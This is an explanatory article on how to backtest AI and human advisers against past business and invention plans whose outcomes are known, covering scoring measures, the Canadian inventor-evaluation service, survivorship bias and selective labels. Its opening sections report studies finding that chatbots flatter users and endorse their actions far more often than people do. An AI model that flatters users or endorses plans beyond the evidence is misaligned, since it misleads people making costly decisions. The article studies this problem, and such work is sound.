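# Testing AI advisers on past business and personal plans whose results are known

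## What it means to test an adviser on past plans

People about to open a shop, change careers or move abroad often ask someone else whether the plan is a good one, and many now ask an AI system. A backtest is one way to check the answers. The tester shows past plans to an adviser, either a person or an AI system, as if their outcomes were still unknown, and compares the adviser's verdicts with what happened. An endorsement is a verdict that the plan should go ahead, and it may be a plain yes, a grade or a probability of success. The main worry about AI advisers is over-endorsement, which means endorsing more plans, or endorsing them more strongly, than the evidence available at the time justifies.

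Suppose a cook with $60,000 in savings asks a chatbot whether to open a café. There is an empty unit on the high street, the nearest bakery is two miles away, and the landlord wants a signature by Friday. The chatbot replies that the plan is promising and the cook should go ahead. Nobody can tell by Friday whether that advice is right, because the café's success depends on later events, such as a rent rise or a rival across the road, and may take years to become clear. If the cook keeps the old job instead, nobody will ever learn whether the café would have succeeded.

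A café plan from 2015 has a known result: somebody signed the lease, and the café either closed or is still trading. The tester can write down an outcome label (the recorded result, coded as success or failure) and compare the adviser's verdict with it. The label records only what happened, which is not quite the same as whether signing was sensible, so old plans are an imperfect answer key.

Questions like the cook's are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) sampled a million conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and found that roughly 6% sought personal guidance. Of those, 26% concerned work and careers and 11% personal finance. A Claude model graded the guidance conversations and found sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or praise, in 9% of them. One of its checks was whether the praise was in proportion to the merit of the idea, which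 the model had to estimate. It could not see what users did next or how things went for them, and Anthropic proposes follow-up interviews to find out.

### Endorsement measured against human opinion

Much of the case that AI systems say yes too often rests on one study by researchers at Stanford and Carnegie Mellon, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*. It appeared first as a preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) and then in *Science* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). Between March and August 2025, the researchers gave three sets of prompts to 11 language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and several of Meta's Llama models.

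One set held 3,027 requests for personal advice, each with a human reply from Reddit or from a professional advice columnist. Another held 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were at fault. The researchers kept only posts where the crowd judged the writer to be in the wrong. The remaining 6,560 prompts were statements describing possibly harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document.

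For the advice requests and the harmful acts, GPT-4o sorted every reply into explicit endorsement, explicit non-endorsement, implicit endorsement, or neutral. The headline measure uses only the explicit replies:

action endorsement rate = explicit endorsements ÷ (explicit endorsements + explicit non-endorsements)

On the advice requests, humans affirmed users' actions 39% of the time, and Cheng and colleagues report that the models' rate was 48% higher on average (47% in the preprint). The models sided with the writer in 51% of the Reddit quarrels and endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. Overall, AI affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did (50% in the preprint), a figure that has been widely repeated.

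Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* gives the 49% figure for the advice requests and the Reddit posts combined. The human rate on the Reddit posts is zero, and no rate can be 49% higher than zero, so the figure only makes sense as a difference in percentage points. On ordinary advice, that would mean the models affirmed the user about 87% of the time against 39% for people, which is more than double. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a chatbot as "49 percent more likely" than a human to affirm the user, which makes the gap sound smaller than it was.

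The cook can learn less from this large gap than one might hope, because it compares the models' advice with other people's opinions. The researchers deliberately kept only advice questions with no objective answer, and a Reddit commenter who told a stranger not to quit a job had no more access to the result than the chatbot did. If models endorse 87% of the time and people 39%, the models may be too generous, the people too harsh, or both. The zero on the Reddit posts also reflects how the posts were selected, since an adviser that condemned every writer would have matched the crowd perfectly on that set.

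Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University raised a related objection in a July 2026 letter to *Science*, quoted in *Consequences of A.I. Sycophancy* (Simanaitis, 2026). Meng argued that highly rated comments and expert replies may not capture how people advise one another in real life, where humans flatter too. In their published reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng's team conceded that "any single human baseline is an imperfect comparison point", but defended their choice of people with no stake in the matter and added that their findings held up against a separate baseline of online crowdworkers. That defence is fair for quarrels, where the verdict of disinterested people is arguably what one wants to know, but weaker for a lease.

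Later work has still judged advisers against human opinion. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used the human endorsement rate as the target for general advice and tuned a training method towards it, cutting the average gap across four models from 17.8% to 8.0%. Unlike the earlier study, it also measured how often a model blames Reddit writers whom other users had cleared, which detects a model that blames everyone. But a model tuned to match the human rate is about as agreeable as the people who answer strangers online, which doesn't show whether its users' plans go any better.

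The usual standard for judging business plans is expert opinion, which is unreliable. Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, collected about 3,000 expert scores for 300 product ideas and concluded that pooled scores can be an unreliable target because the experts often disagreed. A review, *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), cites work in which AI ratings of startup plans correlated with those of experienced investors, but both sets of ratings are forecasts and can be wrong about the same startup.

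In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), 1,500 participants made choices in 30 kinds of task, some after a chat with an AI. The chatbot was measurably sycophantic and gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet the chats moved people away from their leanings on average, and accuracy rose by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with a correct answer. Of 249 researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that the AI would strengthen people's initial leanings. An AI can therefore use agreeable language without giving bad advice, but the improvement in accuracy could be measured only on the tasks with a correct answer.

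### A dated plan, a verdict, a result, a score

A backtest starts with a plan as it stood on a particular date. The adviser should see only what the planner could have known then, which is hard to arrange. Qu (2026), in *From Ideas to Actions*, tested AI advisers on startups founded between 2010 and 2024, using short descriptions built from a public company database. Qu scanned the descriptions for hints of the outcome, such as stock-market ticker symbols, and found serious ones in 4.3% of the test sample. They were 1.8 times as common among startups that succeeded. Qu removed them, but concedes that some descriptions draw on present-day website text and may not match what a founder would have written at the start.

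Next the adviser gives a verdict in a form the tester has chosen beforehand. Chatbots often answer that it depends. In the advice part of the study by Cheng and colleagues, only 885 of the median model's 3,027 replies were explicit. The main figures leave out the rest, though the study reports the same pattern when they are included. The tester has to decide how to score a hedged answer. Qu's system can return a pass, a warning or a fail, and Qu scores a warning as a rejection.

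The tester then looks up the result and classifies it by a rule that does not depend on the adviser's verdict. Qu counts a company as a success if it listed on a stock market, was acquired, was delisted (which Qu groups with exits) or raised a late funding round, and as a failure if it closed or went years without serious funding, regardless of profit. More than half of the companies in the wider pool fitted neither description, and Qu left them out of the scoring.

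The tester's last step is to score the adviser by comparing its verdicts with the results. A forward test works the same way, except that the tester records the verdict before the result exists and then waits. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) regard waiting as the gold standard for judging any forecaster. But the wait can last months or years, and by then developers have usually replaced the model, so researchers use past plans instead.

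### Four cells and the measures that come from them

Suppose an adviser has judged 100 past café plans, of which 20 succeeded. The numbers are invented.

| | Succeeded | Failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser endorsed | 16 | 32 | 48 |
| Adviser rejected | 4 | 48 | 52 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The adviser endorsed 16 plans that succeeded (true positives) and 32 that failed (false positives). It turned down 4 that succeeded (false negatives) and 48 that failed (true negatives). The other measures are all ratios of these counts or their sums.

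- The **base rate** is the share of all the plans that succeeded: 20 of 100, or 20%.
- **Precision** is the share of endorsed plans that succeeded: 16 of 48, or 33%.
- **Recall** is the share of successful plans that the adviser endorsed: 16 of 20, or 80%.
- The **false positive rate** is the share of failed plans that the adviser endorsed: 32 of 80, or 40%.

The adviser endorsed 48 of the 100 plans, more than twice the 20 that succeeded, and two-thirds of the plans it endorsed failed. Its verdicts still carry some information, because an endorsed plan was more likely to succeed than one picked at random (33% against 20%). It judged 64 plans correctly, but rejecting every plan would have given 80 correct verdicts.

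The measures are tied together. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false positive rate,

precision = b·r ÷ (b·r + (1 − b)·f)

which here is 0.16 ÷ (0.16 + 0.32), or one third. Precision exceeds the base rate exactly when recall exceeds the false positive rate. An adviser who endorses successes and failures equally often has told the cook nothing, however warm or stern the tone.

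Qu's results fill the same four cells with real companies, 96 successes and 300 failures. A general-purpose language model, given little more than a founding date, some category tags and a one-line description, endorsed 8 of the 396, and 7 of those succeeded. Its precision was 87.5% and its recall 7.3%. A longer procedure, in which a model also searched for evidence about the market and the competition, endorsed 62 of the successes and 37 of the failures, for a precision of 63%, a recall of 65% and a false positive rate of 12%. (Qu chose a sample with far more successes than the 4% in the wider pool, and precision would fall in a pool with fewer.)

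The plain model rejected 98% of the companies it was given, which seems to conflict with chatbots' tendency to endorse nearly everything. The most likely explanation, which Qu did not test, is that the model was making predictions from database entries, not answering a founder who hoped for encouragement. A backtest meant to catch over-endorsement probably needs questions worded the way the cook would word them.

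When the verdict is a probability, the tester can also check calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and the observed frequency of success. Suppose the adviser gave each of the 48 cafés it endorsed a 60% chance. Only a third of them succeeded, so it was far too optimistic about the plans it recommended. If it gave the other 52 a 10% chance, it was about right, since 4 of them (8%) succeeded. However, an adviser can be perfectly calibrated and still useless. One that gives every plan in the table a 20% chance is an example, because it doesn't distinguish between them. Paleka and colleagues also warn that the measure can penalise useful forecasting.

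### Luck, hindsight and memory

These numbers mean little unless the test deals with three problems, one of which is luck. A careful plan can fail because the council digs up the street for a year, and a reckless one can survive because an office block opens next door. In the table, endorsing the careful plan counts as an error and endorsing the reckless one counts as a hit.

People who know how a plan turned out can also bias the test. Hindsight bias is the tendency to think a known result was more foreseeable than it was, and outcome bias is the tendency to rate the same decision as better or worse depending on its result. Both can affect a human adviser who half remembers the company. They can also affect whoever selects and summarises the old plans, and every adviser in the test then reads that person's wording.

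Language models are trained on web text that may include the result of the plan being tested, a problem known as contamination. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) describes the output as "accurate but illegitimate predictions". A contaminated model would endorse the plans that succeeded, reject the rest and show no over-endorsement in any of the four cells. It could still be too ready to advise the cook to sign on Friday, because nobody has yet written about how that café turned out.

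## A human precedent: Canada's evaluation service for inventors

The closest human precedent for such a test comes from the Inventor's Assistance Program in Waterloo, Ontario. The program began advising people on whether to pursue their inventions in 1976, and by 2000 it had evaluated more than 13,000 ideas. Åstebro and Koehler (2007), in *Calibration Accuracy of a Judgmental Process that Predicts the Commercial Success of New Product Ideas*, compared its verdicts with what became of the ideas. The analysts had recorded their verdicts years earlier, so the comparison in effect tested predictions made before the outcomes were known.

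The Canadian Innovation Centre, which ran the programme, grew out of the University of Waterloo's technology transfer office. In 1995 it charged a fee of Cdn $262, according to *Profitable Advice* (Åstebro and Gerchak, 2001). The fee covered about half the cost, and the Canadian government paid the rest. Inventors had spent an average of Cdn $6,625 of their own money by the time of the evaluation. The successful inventions listed in *Innovation Exit* (Åstebro and Simons, 2003) include a new milk container, a padded T-shirt for hockey players and a toilet tissue holder.

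### Thirty-seven ratings and one grade

An inventor filled in a questionnaire and sent a description of the idea, along with any patent applications, sketches or test reports. An analyst, typically an engineer, searched databases and the centre's library of past reviews for similar products. Analysts avoided personal contact with inventors because they saw their job as giving an outsider's view to someone who might be too hopeful.

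The analyst then rated the idea on 37 points, giving each an A (very good), a B (moderate) or a C (critical flaw). The points included whether the idea worked better than the alternatives, whether a patent or trade secret could protect it, how accurately anyone could predict its sales, and whether it was likely to be more profitable than other investments.

Analysts used judgment, not a formula, to turn the 37 ratings into an overall grade. One critical flaw was usually enough for a D or an E. Ideas with little novelty typically got a D, and ideas with a technical fault that the analysts thought nobody could correct typically got an E. If an idea had few or no such flaws, the analyst weighed its good and bad points. Colleagues then heard the case at a meeting and agreed on the final grade. Each evaluation took five to seven hours, sometimes spread over several weeks.

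The analysts had little chance to learn from their mistakes. The centre clipped newspaper articles about former clients when it came across them, but this record was patchy and presumably favoured successes. Until 1997, nobody showed the analysts figures on how many of their clients' ideas had reached the market.

### What the inventors said on the telephone

To find out, researchers phoned the inventors. The first survey took a random sample of clients from 1976 to 1993, and about 75% of those reached gave usable answers. The interviewers asked whether the inventor had ever started to sell the invention or an improved version of it, and followed up to check each yes. Any sales revenue counted as success. The centre had changed its criteria in mid-1989, so Åstebro and Koehler kept only the 559 ideas graded between then and 1993. A later survey supplied complete records for another 465 ideas,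 graded between 1994 and 2001.

| Grade and advice | Ideas, 1989–93 | Share sold | Ideas, 1994–2001 | Share sold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: develop | 28 | 71% | 2 | 0% |
| B: may go forward, but collect more data | 38 | 24% | 36 | 17% |
| C: go forward, returns likely modest | 82 | 20% | 38 | 21% |
| D: doubtful, further development not recommended | 341 | 4% | 383 | 7% |
| E: stop | 70 | 1% | 6 | 0% |
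| All | 559 | 11% | 465 | 9% |

Sixty ideas succeeded in the earlier period and 40 in the later one. Åstebro and Koehler counted grades A to C as predictions of success and grades D and E as predictions of failure, which gives the following result for 1989 to 1993.

| | Sold | Never sold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed (A, B or C) | 45 | 103 | 148 |
| Rejected (D or E) | 15 | 396 | 411 |
| Total | 60 | 499 | 559 |

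Recall was 75%, precision 30% and the false positive rate 21%. The paper gives false positives as 69.6%, but that is the share of endorsed ideas that failed. The analysts were right about 441 ideas, or 79%, though an adviser who rejected every idea would have been right about 499.

These measures depend heavily on whether a C counts as an endorsement. Inventors who received a C were advised to launch the product as a limited, part-time effort, which falls well short of predicting that it would sell. If only A and B count as endorsements, precision rises to 44% and recall falls to 48%. If only A counts, precision rises to 71% and recall falls to one-third.

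Counting any sale as a success also sets a low bar. *The Return to Independent Invention* (Åstebro, 2003) examined 75 inventions from the first survey that reached the market and found that 60% of them lost money, while six returned more than 1,400%. Among inventions that sold, the median return was higher for better grades: 26% for those graded A or B, −13% for those graded C and −29% for the few graded D. The typical C invention that reached the market therefore lost its inventor money, though the table counts it as a correct endorsement.

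### Good ranking, inflated odds

Åstebro and Koehler's main finding is that the analysts were good at ranking ideas but poor at judging how likely they were to succeed. The evidence from 1989 to 1993 that they ranked ideas well is strong. In randomly chosen pairs of one idea that sold and one that did not, the one that sold had the better grade about 81% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing.

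A statistical formula that Åstebro and Koehler fitted directly to the results did hardly any better than the analysts, classifying 450 ideas correctly against their 441. It needed only four of the ratings (profitability, development risk, functional performance and legal protection). On the later ideas, the formula's accuracy fell to 66%, while the analysts' was 81%. But complicated judgment may not have been essential. In *The Effectiveness of Simple Decision Heuristics*, Åstebro and Elhedhli (2006) tested a simple rule that counts an idea's good and bad ratings separately, and it predicted 86% of outcomes in a later sample.

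The analysts appear to have become worse at identifying successful ideas after 1993, although Åstebro and Koehler write that they continued to forecast accurately. The percentages in the grade table imply that the analysts endorsed only 14 of the 40 ideas that sold, which lowered recall from 75% to 35%, and that precision fell from 30% to 18%. The chance that a successful idea had a better grade than a failed one dropped to about 60%. Overall accuracy held up, moving from 79% to 81%, because most ideas fail and the analysts had become stricter, giving 83% of ideas a D.

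Some of this decline may be chance, since there were only 40 successes. The second survey was also harder to carry out. Åstebro and Serrano (2013), who use the same survey in *Business Partners, Financing, and the Commercialization of Inventions*, report that the researchers could match only 45% of the inventors on their list to a current address and telephone number. Still, the evidence that these analysts ranked ideas well comes mainly from the first five years.

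The finding about inflated odds takes more work, because the analysts never stated a probability. Åstebro and Koehler inferred one. They coded the ratings on each idea as 1, 0 or −1 and fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for yes/no outcomes, to the analysts' verdicts:

log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + b₁₀x₁₀

Here the x's are the ten ratings that best explained the verdicts, the b's are their weights, and p is the chance that the analysts would endorse an idea with those ratings. The formula reproduced 503 of the 559 verdicts. Åstebro and Koehler then treated p as the analysts' own estimate of the chance that an idea would sell, sorted the ideas into seven bands of p, and calculated the share of each band that had sold.

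That share was consistently lower than p, which they call over-prediction. It also rose too slowly as p increased, so the implied forecasts were too extreme. They measured the error using random support theory, a model of how people arrive at probabilities. One number in the model describes how far a judge leans towards or against success. The analysts' lean was −0.36, slightly against success, but good calibration would have required −2.63.

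Åstebro and Koehler attribute the errors to analysts judging each case on its own features and neglecting its base rate. An analyst would pull two or three similar inventions from the library to anchor the ratings, but nobody counted how many of all the inventions in the library had sold. If this explanation is right, the errors should be worse for inventions whose prospects are harder to predict. To check, Åstebro and Koehler separated 201 ideas with very uncertain demand or development from the other 358. About 4% of the uncertain ideas sold, against 15% of the rest. (The paper prints 0.37 for the uncertain group, but only 0.037 fits the total of 60 successes.) The inferred probabilities were lower for the uncertain ideas, but not by enough.

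The problem with this argument is that p measures willingness to endorse an idea. An analyst might reasonably tell someone to go ahead, part-time, with a cheap idea that has a one-in-five chance of success. The probabilities from a logistic regression also always average to the share of yes verdicts in the data used to fit it, here 148 of 559, or 26%. Since 11% of the ideas sold, the method was bound to show over-prediction on average, whatever odds the analysts had in mind. Counting a C as a no would have removed most of the gap between the two percentages.

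Some direct evidence also suggests that the analysts knew the odds. Before seeing any figures, the senior analyst said the centre expected fewer than 10% of ideas to succeed commercially, which was about right. *Basic Statistics on the Success Rate and Profits for Independent Inventors* (Åstebro, 1998) reports that 6.5% of inventions in the first survey as a whole reached the market. So the analysts may have known roughly what the base rate was and left it out of the grades, which they meant as recommendations.

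The effect on the inventor is much the same, because someone who reads "go forward" may well assume the chances of success are better than one in five. Åstebro and Koehler propose a simple remedy, which is to look up the grade in a table of past results and report the share that succeeded. For inventions graded C, the table would have given a fairly accurate estimate, since that grade's success rate hardly changed between the two periods. But it would have given two inventors with A grades a 71% chance of success, and neither sold anything.

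### Advice that brings about its own result

Suppose an inventor receives an E, gives up and never sells the invention. The survey records a failure and the analyst gets credit for a correct rejection, although the invention might have sold if the inventor had carried on. An A can help an invention succeed by persuading the inventor to spend more or a backer to invest. If grades had enough influence, they would match the results even if the analysts knew nothing about inventions.

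*Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit* (Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza, 2007) found that 29% of inventors kept spending money after the centre advised them to stop, and 51% kept spending time. Optimists went on to spend 166% more than pessimists. Past spending also mattered, and an inventor who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000. Overconfidence was more common among the inventors than in the general population, but it made no difference to whether they persevered. Adomdza's Waterloo thesis, *Why Do Inventors Continue When Experts Say Stop?*, found that inventors discounted the advice more heavily the longer they had worked on the invention.

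The number of inventors who persisted despite the advice limits how much effect it can have had, but 71% did stop spending money. Some of them were probably about to give up anyway. Others may have had a product that would have sold, but a telephone survey can't identify them.

Much of the difference between endorsed and rejected ideas from 1994 to 2001 could have come from the inventors' effort. The analysts rejected 389 ideas in those years, and 26 of them sold. In the extreme case that all 26 belonged to the 29% of inventors who kept spending, about 23% of the rejected ideas that inventors kept spending on reached the market, compared with 18% of all the endorsed ones. The comparison is rough, since those who persevered may have had better ideas than those who quit, and some inventors with good grades must have quit too.

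Åstebro and Koehler think a grade had only a small effect on an idea's chance of reaching the market. They rely on a 2004 analysis in which Åstebro and Chen estimated this effect after allowing for the idea's expected quality, which was itself a statistical estimate corrected for selection. Åstebro and Chen concluded that inventors' efforts mostly followed the quality of their ideas, and that a good or bad review changed an inventor's own expectations only a little. This is somewhat reassuring, but the service did not assign grades at random, so the conclusion depends on how accurate the estimate of quality was.

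In Åstebro and Serrano's data, 34% of inventions with a favourable grade later attracted a business partner, against 17% of the others. Inventions with a partner reached the market 30% of the time, and those without one 6% of the time. Even if the grade caused the whole difference in partnering, and partners caused the whole difference in reaching the market, that would add only about 4 percentage points to the success rate of endorsed ideas (0.17 × 0.24). The gap between endorsed and rejected ideas in those years was about 12 points, so partners cannot explain most of it.

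Advice can also make its own forecast wrong. Åstebro and Simons point out that an inventor may read the report, fix the flaws it lists and then launch successfully. The survey question counted improved versions, so if an inventor did this after receiving a D, the rating would count as an error by the analysts even though the report had helped.

The problem is more serious in medicine. *When Accurate Prediction Models Yield Harmful Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model used to guide treatment can harm patients and still appear afterwards to distinguish patients with good prospects from those with bad ones. If doctors withhold a treatment from patients whom the model predicts will do badly, those patients may do worse without it, which makes the prediction look correct.

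A backtest avoids part of this difficulty, because an AI system grading the same 559 ideas today could not affect what an inventor did in 1991. But the original grades would still have influenced the recorded outcomes. An AI system that shared the analysts' tastes would score well for rejecting ideas that inventors had abandoned on the analysts' advice.

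## Choosing past plans and deciding what counts as success

The Canadian service had a record of every inventor who paid for an evaluation, including the many whose ideas failed. To run the same comparison on an AI adviser, a tester needs an equally complete collection of business plans, each as its owner wrote it at the time, and such collections are rare.

### Where to find old plans

Competitions are a good source of past plans because entrants write to a deadline and judges score the losers as well as the winners. The largest, YouWiN!, offered grants to Nigerians aged 40 or under who wanted to start or expand a business. *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard* (McKenzie and Sansone) compares the judges' scores from its first year with how the firms later performed. *Reducing Information Frictions in Venture Capital* (Howell, 2017) uses private rankings from 87 competitions in the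 United States. Mentoring services also keep files on the people they advise. MIT's service gives free advice to students, staff and alumni with an idea for a business, and *Are "Better" Ideas More Likely to Succeed?* (Scott, Shu and Lubynsky, 2015) traces eight years of its clients.

| | Nigerian competition | US competitions | MIT mentoring service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ventures | 2,506 | 4,328 | 652 |
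| Period | 2011 round | 2007–2016 | 2005–2012 |
| What the evaluators judged | A written plan averaging 13,000 words, with financial spreadsheets | A pitch of 5 to 15 minutes | A short summary by the service's staff |
| Results | Operating or not, employees, sales and profits after three years | Outside investment, survival, ten or more employees, acquisition or stock-market listing | Full-time launch, outside investment, regular sales |
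| Where the results came from | Surveys | LinkedIn and startup databases | Web searches and the service's files |

The Nigerian plans would suit a backtest best, since they cover the market, the competition, the risks and three years of projections. But McKenzie and Sansone had no access to the plans' text and worked from application forms, survey answers and scores. The collection is also short of bad plans. Of 23,844 applicants, 4,517 submitted a plan, and 2,400 of those reached the semi-finals. The researchers followed nearly all the semi-finalists but only 199 of the roughly 2,100 people whose plans did not get that far. A test for over-endorsement needs plans that an adviser should reject, and the researchers did not track the results of most of those.

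Howell's competitions attracted startups that hoped to grow fast, and the data contain no restaurants or other small local businesses like the cook's café. The judges also heard live pitches, which a tester can't show to a chatbot unless somebody recorded them.

Staff wrote the MIT summaries in a standard format when each founder joined the service, which turned almost nobody away. However, they described every venture positively and rarely questioned whether its technology would work. That tone might lead an AI adviser to endorse many of the ideas. Because the tone varied little, a test could still show whether the adviser ranks better ideas above worse ones, but the number it endorsed would be hard to interpret.

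Human evaluators had mixed results on these collections. The Nigerian scores were almost unrelated to later success, while the American judges' rankings predicted it. MIT's mentors could pick out the better ideas only in fields such as hardware and medical devices. The journal version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures and reports the same pattern.

Grant agencies and accelerators (programmes that give young companies coaching and often money) hold detailed applications, including rejected ones, which they seldom publish. Researchers can sometimes get access, as Howell did for an earlier study of US energy department grants. In that study, the officials' rankings did not predict how the firms performed.

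Crowdfunding pages are easier to get, and they usually remain even when a campaign misses its target. But the result is typically only whether strangers pledged enough money within a few weeks, before the business has had to deliver anything.

The University of Maryland's *Business Plan Archive* (2002) comes close to what a tester would want. According to the Library of Congress, the project gathered business plans, presentations and other documents from more than 2,000 failed and successful internet startups of 1994 to 2001. But access to the preserved files was restricted as of June 2026, according to a catalogue entry.

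### Failures that left no documents

The Maryland project had to rescue its documents because companies' paperwork tends to be lost when they close. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, wrote in *Vicarious Learning, Under-Sampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that the available examples contain too few failures, because only surviving organisations can be observed and business books concentrate on the most successful of them. Startup databases have the same weakness. *The Science of Startups* (2023) warns that Crunchbase, a widely used database of companies and their funding, probably under-represents companies that failed, especially those that failed early.

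The effect on an adviser's score depends on which failures are missing. In the example of the invented adviser who judged 100 café plans, suppose half of the 80 failed plans are missing. The missing plans are random in the middle column, but in the last column they are the ones with the most obvious faults, all of which the adviser would have rejected.

| | All 100 plans | 40 failures missing at random | 40 obvious failures missing |
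|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsed and succeeded | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Endorsed and failed | 32 | 16 | 32 |
| Rejected but succeeded | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rejected and failed | 48 | 24 | 8 |
| Base rate | 20% | 33% | 33% |
| Precision | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 40% | 40% | 80% |

If the failures disappeared at random, half of the endorsed plans left in the data succeeded instead of a third, and the adviser looks much less prone to endorsing too many plans. If only the hopeless plans disappeared, the adviser appears to have no skill, because it endorses failures as often as successes. The second pattern is probably closer to what happens, since a plan with an obvious flaw is more likely to collapse before anyone records it in a database. A tester can't correct for this without some idea of how many failures are missing and what they were like.

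Leaving failures out of a test also favours advisers who like bold plans. Suppose 50 cafés borrow heavily to open on the busiest street and 50 start small on a side street. Half of the bold cafés make $100,000 and half lose $100,000 and close, while every cautious café breaks even. The two strategies do equally well on average, but a tester who can find only the cafés still trading will see 25 bold ones that made $100,000 each and 50 cautious ones that made nothing. An adviser who endorsed every bold plan will seem never to have been wrong. Denrell gave a similar warning about persistence, according to Krakovsky (2004). Founders who ignore early setbacks and win over doubters are well placed to succeed, but just as well placed to lose a great deal of other people's money. A language model trained on many business books may have the same bias towards boldness, which would raise its score on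 a test built from survivors.

People can also err the other way and overestimate how many companies failed. *Lessons of the Last Bubble*, in strategy+business, reports that the Maryland researchers took a random sample of companies that had sought venture capital in 1999 and found that 48% survived for five years. Most people guess that about 90% of dot-com companies failed, according to the Bend Bulletin's *Survival lessons from archives of dot-com era*. A tester who compiled dot-com plans from memory or from famous news stories might therefore include too many failures.

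Gaps in a database can also cause successes to be recorded as failures. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether launches on Product Hunt, a website where people announce new products, can predict which companies will raise a Series A (typically a startup's first large round of venture capital). About 80% of the launches with working websites had no matching Crunchbase record, and the benchmark codes a company without a match as a failure. Some of these companies did raise money, so an adviser who endorsed one of them would be wrongly marked down.

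The safest remedy is to start from a list made before the results existed, such as a competition's entry log, and look for every name on it, which takes work. Howell found 765 name changes among the 4,328 ventures, and each could have made an operating company look closed. Even after this search, only 15% of the ventures matched a Crunchbase record and 45% matched a LinkedIn page.

### Plans that nobody carried out

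A careful search can find cafés that failed, but there are no results for a café that never opened. *The Selective Labels Problem*, by Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, named this difficulty in 2017, using the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them. The released defendants are not a random sample, so an algorithm's score on them may not hold for all defendants.

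Alexander D'Amour of Google DeepMind met the same problem while helping a company that made small loans. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, D'Amour (2025) explains that it affects only one kind of disagreement. If the loan officer approved a borrower whom the AI would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right. If the officer refused a borrower whom the AI would have approved, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. A test for over-endorsement mostly concerns the second case, where the AI says yes to something a sensible person turned down.

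Suppose that, besides the 100 people who opened cafés, another 100 wrote plans and then dropped them. Suppose also that the adviser would have endorsed 30 of the dropped plans, bringing its endorsements to 78. If all 30 would have failed, the adviser's true precision is 16 out of 78, or 21%. If all 30 would have succeeded, it is 46 out of 78, or 59%. The 33% that the tester calculates from the opened cafés could therefore be too high or too low.

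A more lenient adviser might give the same verdicts on the opened cafés but endorse 90 of the dropped plans. A backtest on opened cafés would give the two advisers identical scores, but the lenient adviser's true precision could be anywhere from 12% to 77%. If people mostly drop plans for good reasons, it is probably near the bottom of that range. D'Amour describes a general version of this result, in which uncertainty about an AI's performance grows in proportion to the share of cases that the AI would accept and the human refused.

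Some missing results can still be found. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes results that exist but are hidden from results that never existed. A cook who is refused a bank loan may still open the café with an aunt's money, and a researcher can find out how it did, but if the cook keeps the old job, the café never has a result. The Nigerian study handles this well because it surveyed people who didn't win a grant as well as those who did, and 58% of the non-winners were running a business three years later. A study of winners alone would have missed them. Similarly, testing credit algorithms only on approved borrowers misstates their accuracy for all applicants, a finding cited in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025).

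Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution for decisions made by many people. The tester starts with the most lenient judge, who released most of the defendants an algorithm would release. The tester then sees what happens as the algorithm becomes stricter. For business plans, the equivalent is a programme that accepts nearly everyone, like MIT's. But the founders there did the selecting themselves, and 53.5% of the ventures never had a founder working on them full-time.

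Scott and colleagues counted a venture that never launched as one that never reached regular sales. The Canadian survey treated abandoned inventions similarly. In the café example, this choice gives a precision of 21%, the lowest possible figure, because it assumes that every dropped plan would have failed. Scott and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis using only ventures that somebody had pursued full-time, and the link between mentors' interest and later sales remained strong. A tester of AI advisers could do the same and report both scores. If the scores differ a lot, the result depends mainly on plans that nobody tried.

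### The text as it stood before the result

A plan found on a business's website can reveal how the business did, even if the page never mentions success. If a café posted its plan in 2015 and is now thriving, the owner has probably updated the page since then, adding the brunch menu that proved popular and dropping the delivery service that didn't. A café that closed in 2017 will have left its page as it was, or no page at all. An adviser that reads both plans may prefer the first because it seems more realistic, but the owner learned those details by running the business.

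*A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success* (2024) shows how to avoid this with a database. The researchers used historical Crunchbase data to predict events from 2016 to 2020 from each company's profile as it stood at the end of 2015. Even so, a company founded in early 2013 had been running for almost three years by then, so its profile may describe what the company had become rather than the plan it started from.

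Jafari, Mobini Dehkordi and colleagues (2025), in *Deconstructing the Crystal Ball*, reviewed 57 studies that used machine learning to predict startup success and found that only a minority explicitly guarded against using later information. Doing so can shrink the sample considerably. *DIALECTIC* (2026), which tests a team of AI agents on startup investments, excluded more than 90% of its original companies, mainly to avoid this problem. The human investors used for comparison had backed only six of the 259 companies that remained. Even then, some of the data came from a single database snapshot taken in January 2022, after some of the funding decisions that the agents had to judge.

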